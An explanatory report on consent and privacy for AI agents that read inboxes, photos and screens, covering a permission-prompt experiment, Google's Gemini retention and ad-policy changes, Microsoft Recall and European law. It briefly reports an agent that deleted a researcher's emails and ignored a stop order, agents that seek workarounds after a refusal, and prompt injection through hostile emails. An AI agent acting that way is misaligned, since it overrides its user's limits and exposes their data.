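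Many people also approved things they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, everyone had answered questions about similar actions, including whether an assistant should read their financial accounts to help them budget when they hadn't asked it to. People in the group with standing rules received 56 prompts about actions to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw a specific case, but their earlier refusals were a weak guide to what they did when prompted.

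### Why "ask" decided so little

The standing rules failed mainly because people used most of them to put off the decision. Of the 140 rules the group wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. When the prompts came, the group approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. These approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under standing rules.

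Choosing "ask" instead of "allow" or "never" postpones the decision to a moment when the person is busy with something else. Choosing "never" for private information would not have blocked any of the day's tasks, because none required the assistant to read private information. People couldn't know that when they set the rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". It is sensible to want to keep one's options open when a category is as broad as "private information", which could cover both a bank statement and a friend's address.

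The approval rates of 65% and 74% for private data exaggerate the problem somewhat because they exclude the 10 people who had chosen "never", who didn't see these prompts and were probably the most protective. Of all 35 people, including the 2 whose rules let the assistant read without asking, 17 (49%) let it read their bank transactions and 19 (54%) let it read their private messages. Both figures are still well above the 35% among people who approved everything by hand. Yan's study doesn't show why this gap remains, but writing a rule may make people feel that they have already dealt with the risk.

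All three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them, although some stopped 40% of the overreach and others 60%. Brandimarte and colleagues saw something similar with privacy settings, where a feeling of control went together with more disclosure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI coding agents, and their confidence hardly changed from task to task while their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and reviewed the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A company that surveys users about whether its prompts work will therefore probably get reassuring answers from people the prompts aren't protecting.

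Yan's experiment is small and has a single author. The accounts and money were imaginary, which may have made people more relaxed about both. Yan assigned the first 100 submissions at random but then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, so those later participants weren't randomly assigned. This flaw doesn't seem to have produced the result. In the first round, the standing-rules group, which had only 16 people, blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved everything, compared with an adjusted gap of 20 points in the full sample. The gap between standing rules and automated review is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

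The 60% that people blocked when every request needed their approval is probably higher than it would be in real use. Seven of the 18 requests were overreach, so people had a reason to refuse at least every few minutes, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. If an assistant overstepped only once in several hundred requests, its user would have far more time to stop paying attention. On the other hand, people would have more reason to read a prompt about their own bank account. Only a study in real accounts over several weeks could show which effect is stronger.

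### When no prompt appears

Yan's simulated assistant had to ask before reading private messages, at least for people who hadn't decided in advance whether to allow it. Real assistants often read without asking. Claude, for example, reads a linked inbox without a prompt by default, and in Claude Code, reading and searching files also skips the automated reviewer. Companies mainly check sending, changing and deleting. This makes sense for limiting damage, since reading an email changes nothing in the inbox, while a sent email can't be recalled. It also means that when an assistant reads more than the task requires, the only consent is the one the user gave when they linked the account.

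Agents can also do more than users asked without crossing a permission boundary, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described. The study notes that agents are designed to look for another way to finish the task after a user says no. A refusal may therefore block only one way of reaching an outcome, and the user has to recognize the next attempt as the same request in a different form.

Even a firm "never" works only if the software recognizes which actions it covers. A rule against deleting things fails if the software doesn't recognize that a tool called "archive and purge" deletes. In Yan's experiment, a person had sorted all 18 actions by hand. In a separate test, an AI model read the names and descriptions of tools that agents can use and labeled each by what it does, such as sending, spending or deleting. Three people had labeled 120 of the same tools. On the 100 that Yan kept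 for the test, the model's main label fitted the human one 90% of the time, and its full set of labels matched exactly 69% of the time.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% that it should have let through. When the system sent doubtful cases to the user instead, misses fell to 11% and unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The model was also inconsistent. When Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels on different tries. Yan included many ambiguous and risky tools on purpose, so the error rate for common apps should be lower. But Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, and the labels covered only what a tool can do in general, not what the agent was about to do with it. Yan concluded that the labeling isn't reliable enough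 to be the only safeguard.

A user who only tells the agent to ask first has even less protection. Yan cites the case of an AI safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and didn't stop when told to. The instruction was just text for the model to interpret. If separate software had enforced the confirmation, it would have blocked the first deletion until the researcher answered.

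## What can happen to the data after a user says yes?

Once a user links an inbox, the company running the AI agent can save details from emails in chats, show them to human reviewers and use them to train later models. Some of these copies remain after the user unlinks the inbox or deletes the email. The company can also change its rules later. In October 2026 Google began allowing details from linked Gmail and Photos accounts to influence ads, even for people who had already linked them.

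### One email's path through Gemini

For example, a user who has linked Gmail to Gemini might ask it to suggest restaurants for an upcoming trip. Their inbox contains a hotel confirmation with their name, the dates, a booking code and a request for a wheelchair-accessible room.

Gemini first determines whether anything in the inbox would help. *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it may retrieve nothing, a summary or the full text of an email, depending on how it interprets the request. The user can't know in advance which it will be.

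Besides Gemini's reply, Google collects information from connected apps and the intermediate steps the model took, which it calls "model thinking steps". If Gemini uses a hotel booking to recommend a restaurant, the booking could therefore be in Google's records even if the reply names only the restaurant.

If the guest then asks Gemini to reserve a table, some details may leave Google. Gemini shares what a task requires with other services and outside companies, and Google warns that this can include information the user finds sensitive. Each recipient handles the data under its own policy. A restaurant might reasonably need to know about the wheelchair, but the guest would have given that detail to the hotel, not the restaurant.

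Google then saves the chat, for 18 months by default. If the guest turns off the Keep activity setting, Google holds new chats for only 72 hours and stops training on them, but Gemini loses access to Gmail. Human reviewers may still see chats when Google is dealing with safety or abuse. Sending feedback also gives Google up to 24 hours of earlier chats, including any data from connected apps. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years.

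### Can a human reviewer read the email?

Google has reviewers read some Gemini chats but doesn't say how many. The reviewers judge whether replies were inaccurate, harmful or low-quality, and they suggest better ones.

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside contractors. This makes a chat harder to trace to a person, but it also prevents the person from deleting it, so reviewed chats stay for up to three years after a user clears their history. A chat that contains a guest's name and a booking code is not anonymous even without the account link. O'Shei writes that automated filters routinely miss reservation codes and account numbers, but gives no error rate.

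O'Shei also reports that Google promised in 2023 that human reviewers would never see personal documents and emails, and has since reversed that promise. O'Shei's post cites a code repository, not Google's 2023 text, so the reversal is less well documented than the current practice. Google's help page confirms the practice for Search, which people can also link to Gmail and Photos. Google says reviewers there may see summaries, excerpts and inferences from relevant emails. If an email is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file". Reviewers may see text that describes the photos and videos in a linked library, but they don't see the photos and videos themselves unless the user sends feedback or Google is investigating abuse.

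Google advises people not to link apps that contain personal or confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which would rule out most inboxes. The advice is clear, but it is on a help page and may not appear on the screen where people link their accounts. Google also says more generally that reviewers read some Gemini app chats, and those chats can include whatever Gemini retrieved.

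### What training on a linked inbox means

Google promises not to train directly on a linked inbox. However, it does train on "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" drawn from relevant emails and files, according to a help page quoted in PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini*.

An excerpt leaves out most of a long newsletter, but it could include everything that matters in the hotel confirmation, or all of a two-line email from a doctor. Google filters personal details before training, which lowers this risk but doesn't remove it.

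Similarly, Google doesn't train its general models on the original images in a linked photo library, but it may train on summaries and inferences based on them. An inference can reveal more than any single image. For example, several years of birthday cake pictures can show how old a child is and where the family lives. Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* describes a journalist who gave Spark, a Google agent, access to Gmail. Spark worked out the exact ages of the journalist's two children and the names of the whole family.

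The rules also depend on which service holds the data. Google Photos has its own privacy terms, but once a user links it to Gemini or Search, that service's terms apply to the data it receives. According to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, the same happens when someone with a personal account shares Gmail data with Gemini or Search. A person who chose Gmail for its privacy promises may not realize that those promises don't cover the data the other service receives.

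With Anthropic's Claude, the guest could keep Gmail linked and still refuse to let Anthropic train on their data. If they allowed training, Anthropic could keep a reply that repeats the hotel's name and the dates for up to five years in de-identified form, longer than Google keeps a reviewed chat.

### What deleting removes

A user who has second thoughts has several controls, and each removes something different. The table shows what they do in Gemini and Search.

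| What the user does | What changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the email from Gmail | Gemini eventually stops using it, perhaps days later | Chats and search history that repeat its details |
| Unlinks Gmail from Gemini | Gemini can no longer search the inbox | Saved chats |
| Deletes saved Gemini chats | Google removes them from the user's history | Chats that reviewers have read, for up to three years, and anything Gemini passed to other services |
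| Turns off Keep activity | Gemini loses access to Gmail, and Google stops training on new chats | Earlier chats, and new ones for 72 hours |
| Unlinks Gmail from Search | Search can no longer read the inbox | Saved search history, which Google can still use for training and ads |

None of these controls lets the hotel guest remove the email's influence from a model that Google has already trained. To remove as much as possible, the guest would have to unlink Gmail from both Gemini and Search, then delete the history in each.

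If a user turns Keep activity off and later turns it back on, Gemini regains access to the apps they had linked before. Someone who had linked Gmail and turns the setting back on a year later just to save a few chats would also restore Gemini's access to their inbox, based on consent they may have forgotten giving.

### Messages that mislead the agent

Inboxes also contain messages from strangers, and an agent may read them while working on an unrelated request. The model receives both the user's request and the email as text, so it can mistake an instruction in the email for one from the user. Exploiting this is called prompt injection, and it doesn't require breaking into the account because the user has already given the agent access.

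The consent screen determines which accounts an agent can reach, but it doesn't reduce this risk, which depends on what strangers have written in those accounts and how well the model resists it. Someone who reads the whole screen before linking an inbox is as exposed as someone who taps "yes" without reading it. Broader permissions make a successful attack worse, since an agent that can send email can do more damage than one that can only read it.

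Google has strengthened its protection against prompt injection, according to MediaPost, and the latest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks that Trajectory Labs tried. But if the 0.09% success rate in those tests held for email, about 900 of every million hostile messages would succeed, and sending a million messages is cheap. Real attackers can also change their approach when an attack fails.

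The companies warn users that some risk remains. Google tells users that Gemini can unexpectedly make purchases or share their data with third parties, and that they should supervise its tasks closely. Google also says that it doesn't monitor or secure custom apps made by other companies, and that connecting one may expose passwords and accounts to unauthorized access.

Yan's experiment showed that close supervision is hard to sustain even for a few minutes. Nobody is watching when an agent runs a scheduled task overnight.

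### Google's October 2026 change on ads

Google had promised since 2017 not to show ads based on people's Gmail messages. Linking Gmail to Search made that promise harder to interpret. When a user who has linked them asks Search a question, the answer can draw on their email, and Google saves that answer in a history it uses to personalize ads.

Before the change, a reporter asked Google whether it was using this information to target ads. Google spokesperson Allie Bodack said it was not doing so "today", according to Fast Company Middle East. Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that ordinary users had no clear way to find this out and that it had taken a journalist's question to get an answer.

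Until October 16, 2026, Google's privacy policy ruled out personalized ads "based on your content from Drive, Gmail, or Photos". The version that took effect that day added an exception, which begins "unless you choose to make data from these services available" and covers sharing with any other Google product that carries personalized ads. Ghedin's *Blink and you missed it* (2026) shows the two sentences side by side and links to the earlier text in Google's policy archive. The anoni.net community's *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) compares the October 1 and October 16 versions and identifies two related edits. Google now says that Search may process some of the data from linked apps to personalize content, "including ads". It also added "personalized content from Google services" to its description of what ads can be based on.

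In Google's example, a user asks Search about a recent hotel booking, and Search may use details from the confirmation email to suggest things to do nearby. Linking Gmail once gives all of Google's Search services access to it, including Maps, Shopping, Flights, News and Translate, so details from the hotel email could turn up outside the chat in which the user first asked about the trip.

Nothing changes for people who haven't linked their accounts. In a statement that Ars Technica published on October 23, Google said that connecting apps is entirely opt-in and that it won't base ads directly on the Gmail inbox or Photos library. Advertisers don't get access to either, and Google says it doesn't personalize ads on sensitive categories such as health or religion. So the hotel guest's wheelchair request should stay out of ad targeting, but Google could use the destination and dates.

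As with training, the word "directly" does not rule out indirect use. According to anoni.net, Google says in its help page for Search that Search may refer to summaries, excerpts and inferences from email and photos, and adds, "That same info may be used to show you ads."

It is unclear how much this matters in practice because Google has not said how often linked data changes which ads people see. If someone asks Search about a trip and sees an ad for a walking tour in that city, the question alone could have produced the ad. An ad that appears a week later because of something in an old email would be a bigger intrusion. The new wording seems to allow both kinds of ad.

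The exception does not cover Gemini chats for now, and Google tells users, "If this changes, we will communicate it clearly to you." That promise does not extend to everything Gemini passes on. For example, when a user adds a product to a Google shopping basket from Gemini, Google saves the order details in Google Wallet and may use them for ads, depending on the user's settings. Google adds to the confusion by using the name Personal Intelligence for links to both Gemini and Search, which have different rules on ads.

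People can unlink their email to stop Search from using it this way, but they then lose the personalized answers. Mehrotra (2026), in *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads*, reported that opting out limits Personal Intelligence. Shah (2026), in *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, reported that users who unlink Gmail see a warning that Google can still use data it has already collected, including for ads. Shah advises deleting the saved search history too. Neither article mentions Google's account-wide setting for personalized ads, which may let users refuse those ads and keep the link.

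### Can one early yes cover later uses?

Consent can cover uses that a person would have expected when they agreed. Someone who linked Gmail to get better answers about travel would hardly be surprised if Google later improved how Search reads hotel bookings. European privacy law has a related principle, purpose limitation, which restricts reusing data for new purposes.

People who linked Gmail to Search in March 2026 did so when Google's policy ruled out personalized ads based on Gmail. They chose to make their email available to Search, as the policy's exception requires, but they could not have been agreeing to its use for ads. Sood (2026) writes in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that people who are comfortable with Google using their information to answer a question may object to its using that information to choose their ads.

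Existing users also seem to have received little notice. The change took effect on October 16, and Android Authority, the technology site where Sood writes, was the first to spot it, according to TechSpot's *Google's privacy policy now has a loophole* (2026). Sood's article appeared a week after the change. None of the articles by Sood, Shah and Ghedin mentions an email or a prompt to people who had already linked their accounts. Google may have sent one that they missed, but if it had told every affected user, a reporter probably would not have been the first to spot the change.

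| Change | What existing users received |
|---|---|
| Anthropic asks to train on chats (August 2025) | A request they had to answer to keep using Claude, with the training switch already on |
| Google launches Personal Intelligence in Gemini (January 2026) | A new request for consent, even if they had already linked apps |
| Google allows linked data to influence ads (October 2026) | A revised privacy policy and help page, with no direct notice reported |

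People could hardly have kept up with Google's changes by reading the privacy policy themselves. The policy had at least four versions in 2026, effective April 2 (Google, 2026), May 26, October 1 and October 16. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, logged the move from the May version to the October 1 version. Google also updated its Gemini privacy pages in May, August and October.

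Research on consent fatigue supports the concern that asking again about every change would overwhelm people with requests. A company could instead ask only when it wants to do something it had told users it would not do, which should be rare. For the October change, Google could have left ads based on linked data off for existing users until they agreed. It will face the same choice if it ever wants to use Gemini chats for ads, and adding a sentence to its privacy policy would not be the clear communication it has promised.

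## Does one person's choice protect the other people in their data?

One person's choice doesn't by itself protect the other people in their data. An inbox, a photo library and a contact list are largely about other people, and nobody asks them before the owner links an account to an AI agent. An opt-in default helps them indirectly, because fewer of the people they know will have an agent reading their mail. But they can't refuse, and they usually can't find out that an agent has been given access.

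### People who never see the prompt

The Oxford academic Carissa Véliz objected in WIRED's *The Age of the All-Access AI Agent Is Here* (2025) that even if a user is well informed and genuinely consents, "the people with whom you interact might not be consenting." If a friend's assistant has access to the friend's contacts, email and calendar, she said, its maker is "accessing my data too, and I don't want them to."

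Google acknowledges that, to answer a request, it processes "personal data about others" that the user has made available. Its example is summarizing an email from a named contact. On phones, Gemini can also collect contacts and call and message logs. Google asks users to get permission before they record people in a live conversation with Gemini or use their faces or voices. It gives no such instruction about linking Gmail, and few people could follow one, since an old inbox may hold mail from thousands of senders.

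The user can unlink the inbox and delete the chats, but the person who wrote the email can do neither. European law may allow the sender to object, but they would first have to learn that the user's assistant had read the message. Some of the people affected haven't written anything, like the two children whose exact ages Google's Spark agent worked out from a journalist's Gmail.

One person's privacy depends on what others decide to share, which researchers call interdependent privacy. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal as a well-known case. The company collected data from Facebook users who had agreed to take a survey and from their friends, who knew nothing about it.

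An opt-in default shrinks this exposure but rarely removes it. Suppose Ben exchanges email with 50 people. If access is off by default and one in ten of them turns it on, about five have an assistant that can read Ben's messages, compared with about 45 if access is on by default and one in ten turns it off. But even with the opt-in default, if the 50 people choose independently, the chance that none of them turns access on is only about 0.5%.

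### Microsoft Recall

A computer screen shows what other people write, so a tool that records the screen records their words too. Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, for Copilot+ PCs, a new line of computers with an AI chip. Recall saves an image of the screen every few seconds so the user can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft originally planned to have it on by default.

Critics objected to Recall's default setting and its security. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, researchers found that any program on the machine could read the unencrypted database of images. The following month, Microsoft announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Microsoft also added encryption and required users to confirm their identity with Windows Hello,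 which recognizes a face or fingerprint. Days later it dropped the planned June release and moved Recall to volunteer testers. After more delays, owners of Copilot+ PCs received it as an opt-in feature in April 2025.

The new default gave a choice to the computer's owner, but not to the people whose information appears on the screen. If Ana turns Recall on and opens a chat with Ben, Recall can save Ben's messages regardless of what he has chosen on his own computer.

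Signal, an encrypted messaging app, responded in May 2025 by blocking Recall on Windows 11 by default. Writing for Signal, jlund (2025) explained in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* that Microsoft had given app developers no proper way to keep Recall out. Signal therefore marks its window as protected content, a technique used to stop people from copying films, so any screenshot of the window comes out blank. Other Windows apps can do the same, but screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight may then stop working properly.

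Signal's block is on by default, so it protects Ben's messages on Ana's computer without either of them doing anything. But it works only on the computer where it is switched on, and only Ana can turn it off on hers. If she does, Signal warns her that Windows may capture the chats and use them for features "that may not be private", without mentioning that some of the messages are Ben's. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, has asked for a way for developers to keep AI agents out of their apps altogether. That would move the decision from Ana to Signal, and Ben still would not have a say.

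Microsoft's current safeguards are much stronger than those of 2024. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, each PC user must opt in separately. Recall keeps encrypted snapshots on the device, and Microsoft says it can't view them. Users can pause Recall, delete snapshots and exclude particular apps or websites. Recall skips private browsing windows, and a filter, on by default, reduces the storage of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers. That filter isn't meant to catch a friend's private news, so only the owner's choice to exclude an app, or a block like Signal's, keeps it out. Local storage still helps the friend, because a message in Recall stays on one computer, while one that a cloud assistant retrieves also ends up on the company's servers.

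The security of that one computer is less clear. In April 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hagenah published a tool that copies Recall's images after the owner has signed in, using an ordinary Windows account. Microsoft replied that this doesn't bypass any security boundary, because Windows trusts a signed-in user. Even if Microsoft is right, malware on Ana's computer could collect Ben's messages this way.

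Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall in April 2026, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026), and Microsoft still labels it a preview. A German news article, *Windows 11* (2026), reported in November that Microsoft was probably planning a wider release after some changes. Microsoft is also testing Context Vault, an app to which users add material by hand, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*.

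OpenAI took another approach in August 2026 with Computer History, a ChatGPT feature for Macs. It is off by default and logs clicks, typing and switches between apps instead of capturing the screen, according to Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity*. A log of what Ana types should contain much less of what Ben wrote than screenshots would, although her replies may repeat some of it. Recall and Computer History are both opt-in, so the difference for Ben is what each one records.

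### How one person's "yes" weakens another's "no"

Economists use the term "data externality" for the effect of one person's data on other people's privacy. *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) models a company that needs consent from people who fully understand what they are agreeing to. In the model, the company still collects more data than is good for society, because the people who share reveal something about those who don't.

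Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) explain the mechanism with two users in *Too Much Data*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would pay up to $100 for complete information about any one person. Ana values her privacy at $50, and Ben values his at $300. If their data were unrelated, the company would buy Ana's but not Ben's, which would suit everyone.

Suppose Ana and Ben are close siblings, and either one's data reveals 90% of what the company wants to know about the other. If Ana shares her data, Ben loses 90% of his privacy without having agreed to anything, a loss he values at $270.

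| | Ana refuses | Ana shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's loss if he refuses | $0 | $270 |
| Ben's loss if he shares | $300 | $300 |
| What refusing saves Ben | $300 | $30 |

Ben would now agree for anything worth more than $30, such as a free assistant with a few handy features. Refusing had lost most of its value before anyone asked him, so an observer might wrongly conclude from his agreement that he never cared much about privacy.

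Ben's choice also affects Ana. If she expects him to share, refusing saves her only $5. The company can then get both people's data for about $35. It gains a net $165, while Ana loses $45 and Ben $270, so together the three are $150 worse off than if nobody had shared. Ana and Ben would both prefer that nobody share, but neither can bring that about by refusing alone. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't fix this problem and may make it worse.

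The result depends on some people valuing their privacy highly. If Ben valued his privacy at $80, less than the company would gain, sharing would leave the three better off in total, although Ben would still lose.

Email fits the example in that every message between Ana and Ben is in both inboxes, so if she links hers, his refusal protects none of their correspondence. But in the model, the company uses Ana's data to learn about Ben for its own purposes, whereas Google says it processes other people's data to answer the user's request, not to build profiles of them. If it keeps to that, Ben's loss is smaller than in the example, and comes mainly from what Ana's assistant tells her and from the copies, human review and training that follow.

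### Guessing about people who declined

A company can also learn about people who have no connection to anyone who consented. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) gives the example of the retailer Target, which knew a few customers were pregnant because they had signed up for its baby shower registry. Its analysts worked out how those women's shopping differed from other people's, then searched the other customers' records for the same pattern. Target could then guess which other customers were pregnant, though they had never told it.

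Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for the way data from the few who consent can reveal information about those who refuse. They argue that refusing protects people less as the consenting group becomes more representative, because a pattern found in that group will hold for everyone.

A low opt-in rate is therefore weak protection against this kind of inference. If only 5% of 100 million users let a company train on their chats, the company can still learn from 5 million people. An opt-in default may help a little by making the sample less representative, since people who opt in probably differ from those who don't.

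But the company also needs some information about the person it is guessing about. Target had everyone's purchase records. An AI company that has never seen Ben's messages has nothing to match against the pattern, unless his friends' inboxes supply it. If someone uses Gmail but declines to link it to Gemini, Google still holds the mail, and its own policy is the main limit on what it infers. The guesses can also be wrong, and people can't correct a guess they don't know about.

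### Haven't people always shared letters and photos?

People have traditionally had no veto over who reads a letter once they send it. Secretaries opened their employers' mail, and families shared photos without asking everyone in them. Spam filters scan email automatically, and few senders object. Asking every sender for consent before an agent reads their message would also overwhelm people with requests. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests group consent for agents that act for several people at once, but leaves open whose consent should count when an agent affects a bystander.

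This is a good answer when an assistant does one small task. If Ana's assistant finds Ben's train arrival time in an email and keeps no copy, Ben has arguably lost less privacy than if Ana had asked a colleague to look, because no other person has read the email.

That answer is weaker at scale. A secretary sees one employer's mail, while a single AI company may run the assistants of many of Ben's correspondents. Google may also keep a Gemini chat that mentions the train for months or years, long after a colleague has forgotten it.

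The biggest change agents bring is that they make it easier to infer things about other people. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes how agents can combine traces scattered across messages, email, calendars and documents to infer sensitive facts about people the user knows. A secretary could do that too, but would need days and a reason to do it, whereas an agent can do it as a by-product of answering an ordinary question.

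*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents may carry information from one part of a person's life into another where it doesn't belong. For example, it might be appropriate to mention Ben's illness in an email to Ana, but not in a message that her agent drafts to a client she shares with Ben.

Hussain and colleagues tested how well language models handle data that involves several people, using 97 invented situations such as group photos and shared calendars. Six of the eight models scored above 90% at recognizing that the data belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate. These were open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, well behind today's assistants. Sharing was also inappropriate in every situation, so a model that always objected would have scored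 perfectly on that question. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a current assistant would distinguish harmless from harmful sharing.

Most other protections have only been proposed. Chen and colleagues counted 118 risks that arise when an assistant designed for one user involves other people. Some affect the main user and others affect the people around them. Researchers had built or tested responses to 32 of the risks (27%), including filters that keep bystanders' voices from reaching the model. They had only proposed responses to another 70 and had none for the remaining 16. Most of these cases involved people who were using or talking to an assistant themselves. Only 8 of the 123 roles that Chen and colleagues recorded belonged to people like Ben, who appear in someone else's data without using the assistant.

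## What does the law require, and has it made consent informed?

European law defines consent strictly enough to rule out many online techniques for steering people's choices. But a company doesn't always need consent to let an AI agent read someone's inbox, and in Europe Google relies mostly on other legal grounds. Regulators have made it easier to refuse in several products. On December 4, 2026, Ireland's privacy regulator announced that some companies had dropped plans to train AI on private messages. There is much less evidence that people now understand what they agree to.

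### What counts as consent in Europe

Under Article 4(11) of the GDPR, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and expressed through a statement or a clear action. In 2019, the EU's top court applied this definition to Planet49, an online lottery whose sign-up page had a pre-ticked box for cookies. The court ruled that leaving a box ticked is not consent, and that a website must tell visitors how long its cookies last and whether other companies can read them.

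Article 7 also requires a company to be able to prove that the person agreed, to keep the request separate from other terms, and to write it plainly. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Regulators and courts look at whether a company made its service depend on consent to data use that the service didn't need. Searching an inbox doesn't require training on the resulting chats, so if Google relied on consent for training, it would struggle to defend tying the two together through its Keep activity setting.

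Article 25 requires data protection by default, whether or not a company relies on consent. By default, the company may process only the data it needs for each specific purpose. This duty covers how much data the company collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. Keeping an agent off by default therefore meets only part of the duty. A regulator could also ask why one switch gives the agent access to Gmail, Calendar and Drive together, or why Google keeps chats for 18 months unless the user shortens the period.

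The difficulty with Article 25 is that the company describes the purpose that determines which data is necessary. If the purpose is finding someone's appointments, an agent needs only their calendar, but if it is "personalized help", the agent could need almost any of their data.

### Devices, combined data and deceptive design

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners, requires companies to get consent before storing or reading information on a person's phone or computer, with exceptions such as a service the user expressly asked for, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The rule matters for an agent that reads files on a laptop or call logs on a phone. It matters much less for an agent that reads Gmail, because it reads the copy on Google's servers. The exception probably applies when someone asks an agent to summarize a file on their laptop. It is less clear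 whether it covers a feature that records everything a person types in case it becomes useful.

The Digital Markets Act covers only the largest platforms, which the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs consent that meets the GDPR's standard before it combines data from a service on the Commission's list with data from its other services. If the person refuses, it may not ask again for the same purpose more than once in a year. The first list, in 2023, included Google's Search, YouTube, Maps and Chrome but not Gmail. Linking Gmail to Search falls under the rule because Search is on the list, but linking Gmail only to Gemini may not. The list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

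Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or seriously impair their ability to choose freely. The ban excludes practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already covers, and consent screens for personal data usually fall under the GDPR. Online platforms are also defined as services that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't clearly fit that definition.

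California's privacy law deals with deceptive design more directly, since agreement obtained through "dark patterns" does not count as consent. The state's regulations also say that choosing the more private option can't take longer than choosing the less private one. But California requires consent only in some situations, such as selling the data of children under 16 or persuading someone who has opted out to opt back in. In most others, a company may collect data after giving notice, so the rule on dark patterns in consent will seldom apply when an adult links an inbox.

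### An opt-in that is not legal consent

Under European law, consent is only one of six grounds on which a company can use personal data, and the company chooses which one to rely on. Google relies mainly on two others for Gemini in the EU and the UK, so turning on Gmail access there may not count as consent in law, even though it would in everyday speech.

| Legal ground | What Google uses it for | What Google must be able to show | What the user can do |
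|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Providing Gemini, including with linked apps | The service needs the data | Unlink the app and ask for a portable copy of the data, but not object |
| Legitimate interests | Improving services, training models, and handling other people's data to answer a request | People's rights don't outweigh Google's reasons | Object, after which Google must stop unless it has compelling reasons |
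| Consent | Certain features, such as Voice Match, Memory and the use of audio recordings to improve services | The person gave a free, specific and informed "yes" | Withdraw at any time and ask for a portable copy |

Contract is a sensible legal ground for the basic task, since a person who asks Gemini when their flight leaves wants it to check their data. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's top court set a strict test that requires the data to be objectively indispensable to the service. Reading a flight confirmation to answer a question about the flight would pass easily. Going through vacation photos to answer a question about tires might not, so using more data than the task needs can also be a legal problem.

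Because Google doesn't rely on consent for the link, the conditions in Article 7 don't apply to it. Google must still explain what it does with the data, but it doesn't have to ask about each purpose separately or prove that the user gave informed consent. The user loses little control over the link itself, since they can turn it off at any time.

Users lose more when it comes to training. If Google relied on consent, it would have to leave out anyone who said nothing, but under legitimate interests it can include them unless they object. The same applies to a training switch that a company has already turned on, like the one Anthropic showed its users in 2025. After Planet49, leaving such a switch on could not count as consent in Europe, but a company that relies on legitimate interests can present the switch as a way to object.

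Google offers a request form for people who want to object, but doesn't explain whether someone who objects to training could keep Gmail linked. If they could, Europeans would have a way around the Keep activity requirement, though few are likely to look for it on a legal help page.

Google's position is most open to challenge on sensitive data. To process information about health, religion, politics or sexuality, a company needs explicit consent or another narrow exception, in addition to a legal basis such as contract or legitimate interests. Almost any old inbox contains this kind of information. Google does not include linked apps in its examples of features that rely on consent.

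People who wrote the emails also have a right to object. The GDPR generally requires a company to inform people whose data it obtains from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A company running an assistant could plausibly claim that exception for the thousands of senders in a single inbox.

### What regulators have said about agents

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) describes several weeks of talks between the Irish regulator and global technology companies whose European data practices it oversees. Several had planned to train AI models on data that agents extracted from private message services, but have now committed not to. The regulator called such training a "serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said it breaks the GDPR. It was also concerned that people who write to an agent's owner probably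 don't know about the agent.

This goes further than any consent screen, because it protects users who never read one and the people who email them. But the regulator did not name the companies or publish the commitments. Google, whose Irish subsidiary provides Gemini in most of Europe, has said that it trains on summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from relevant emails. The Irish statement refers to data extracted "through interactions with an agent", which seems to describe this practice. If Google is one of the companies, it will have to change either the practice in Europe or how it describes it.

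Several companies have made commitments to the regulator on sensitive data, and it is still negotiating on this and other issues. For other kinds of training, it reminded people of their right to opt out and encouraged them to learn how to do so at each company. So the companies that made commitments should now have training on private messages turned off for everyone, but other training can continue until a person objects.

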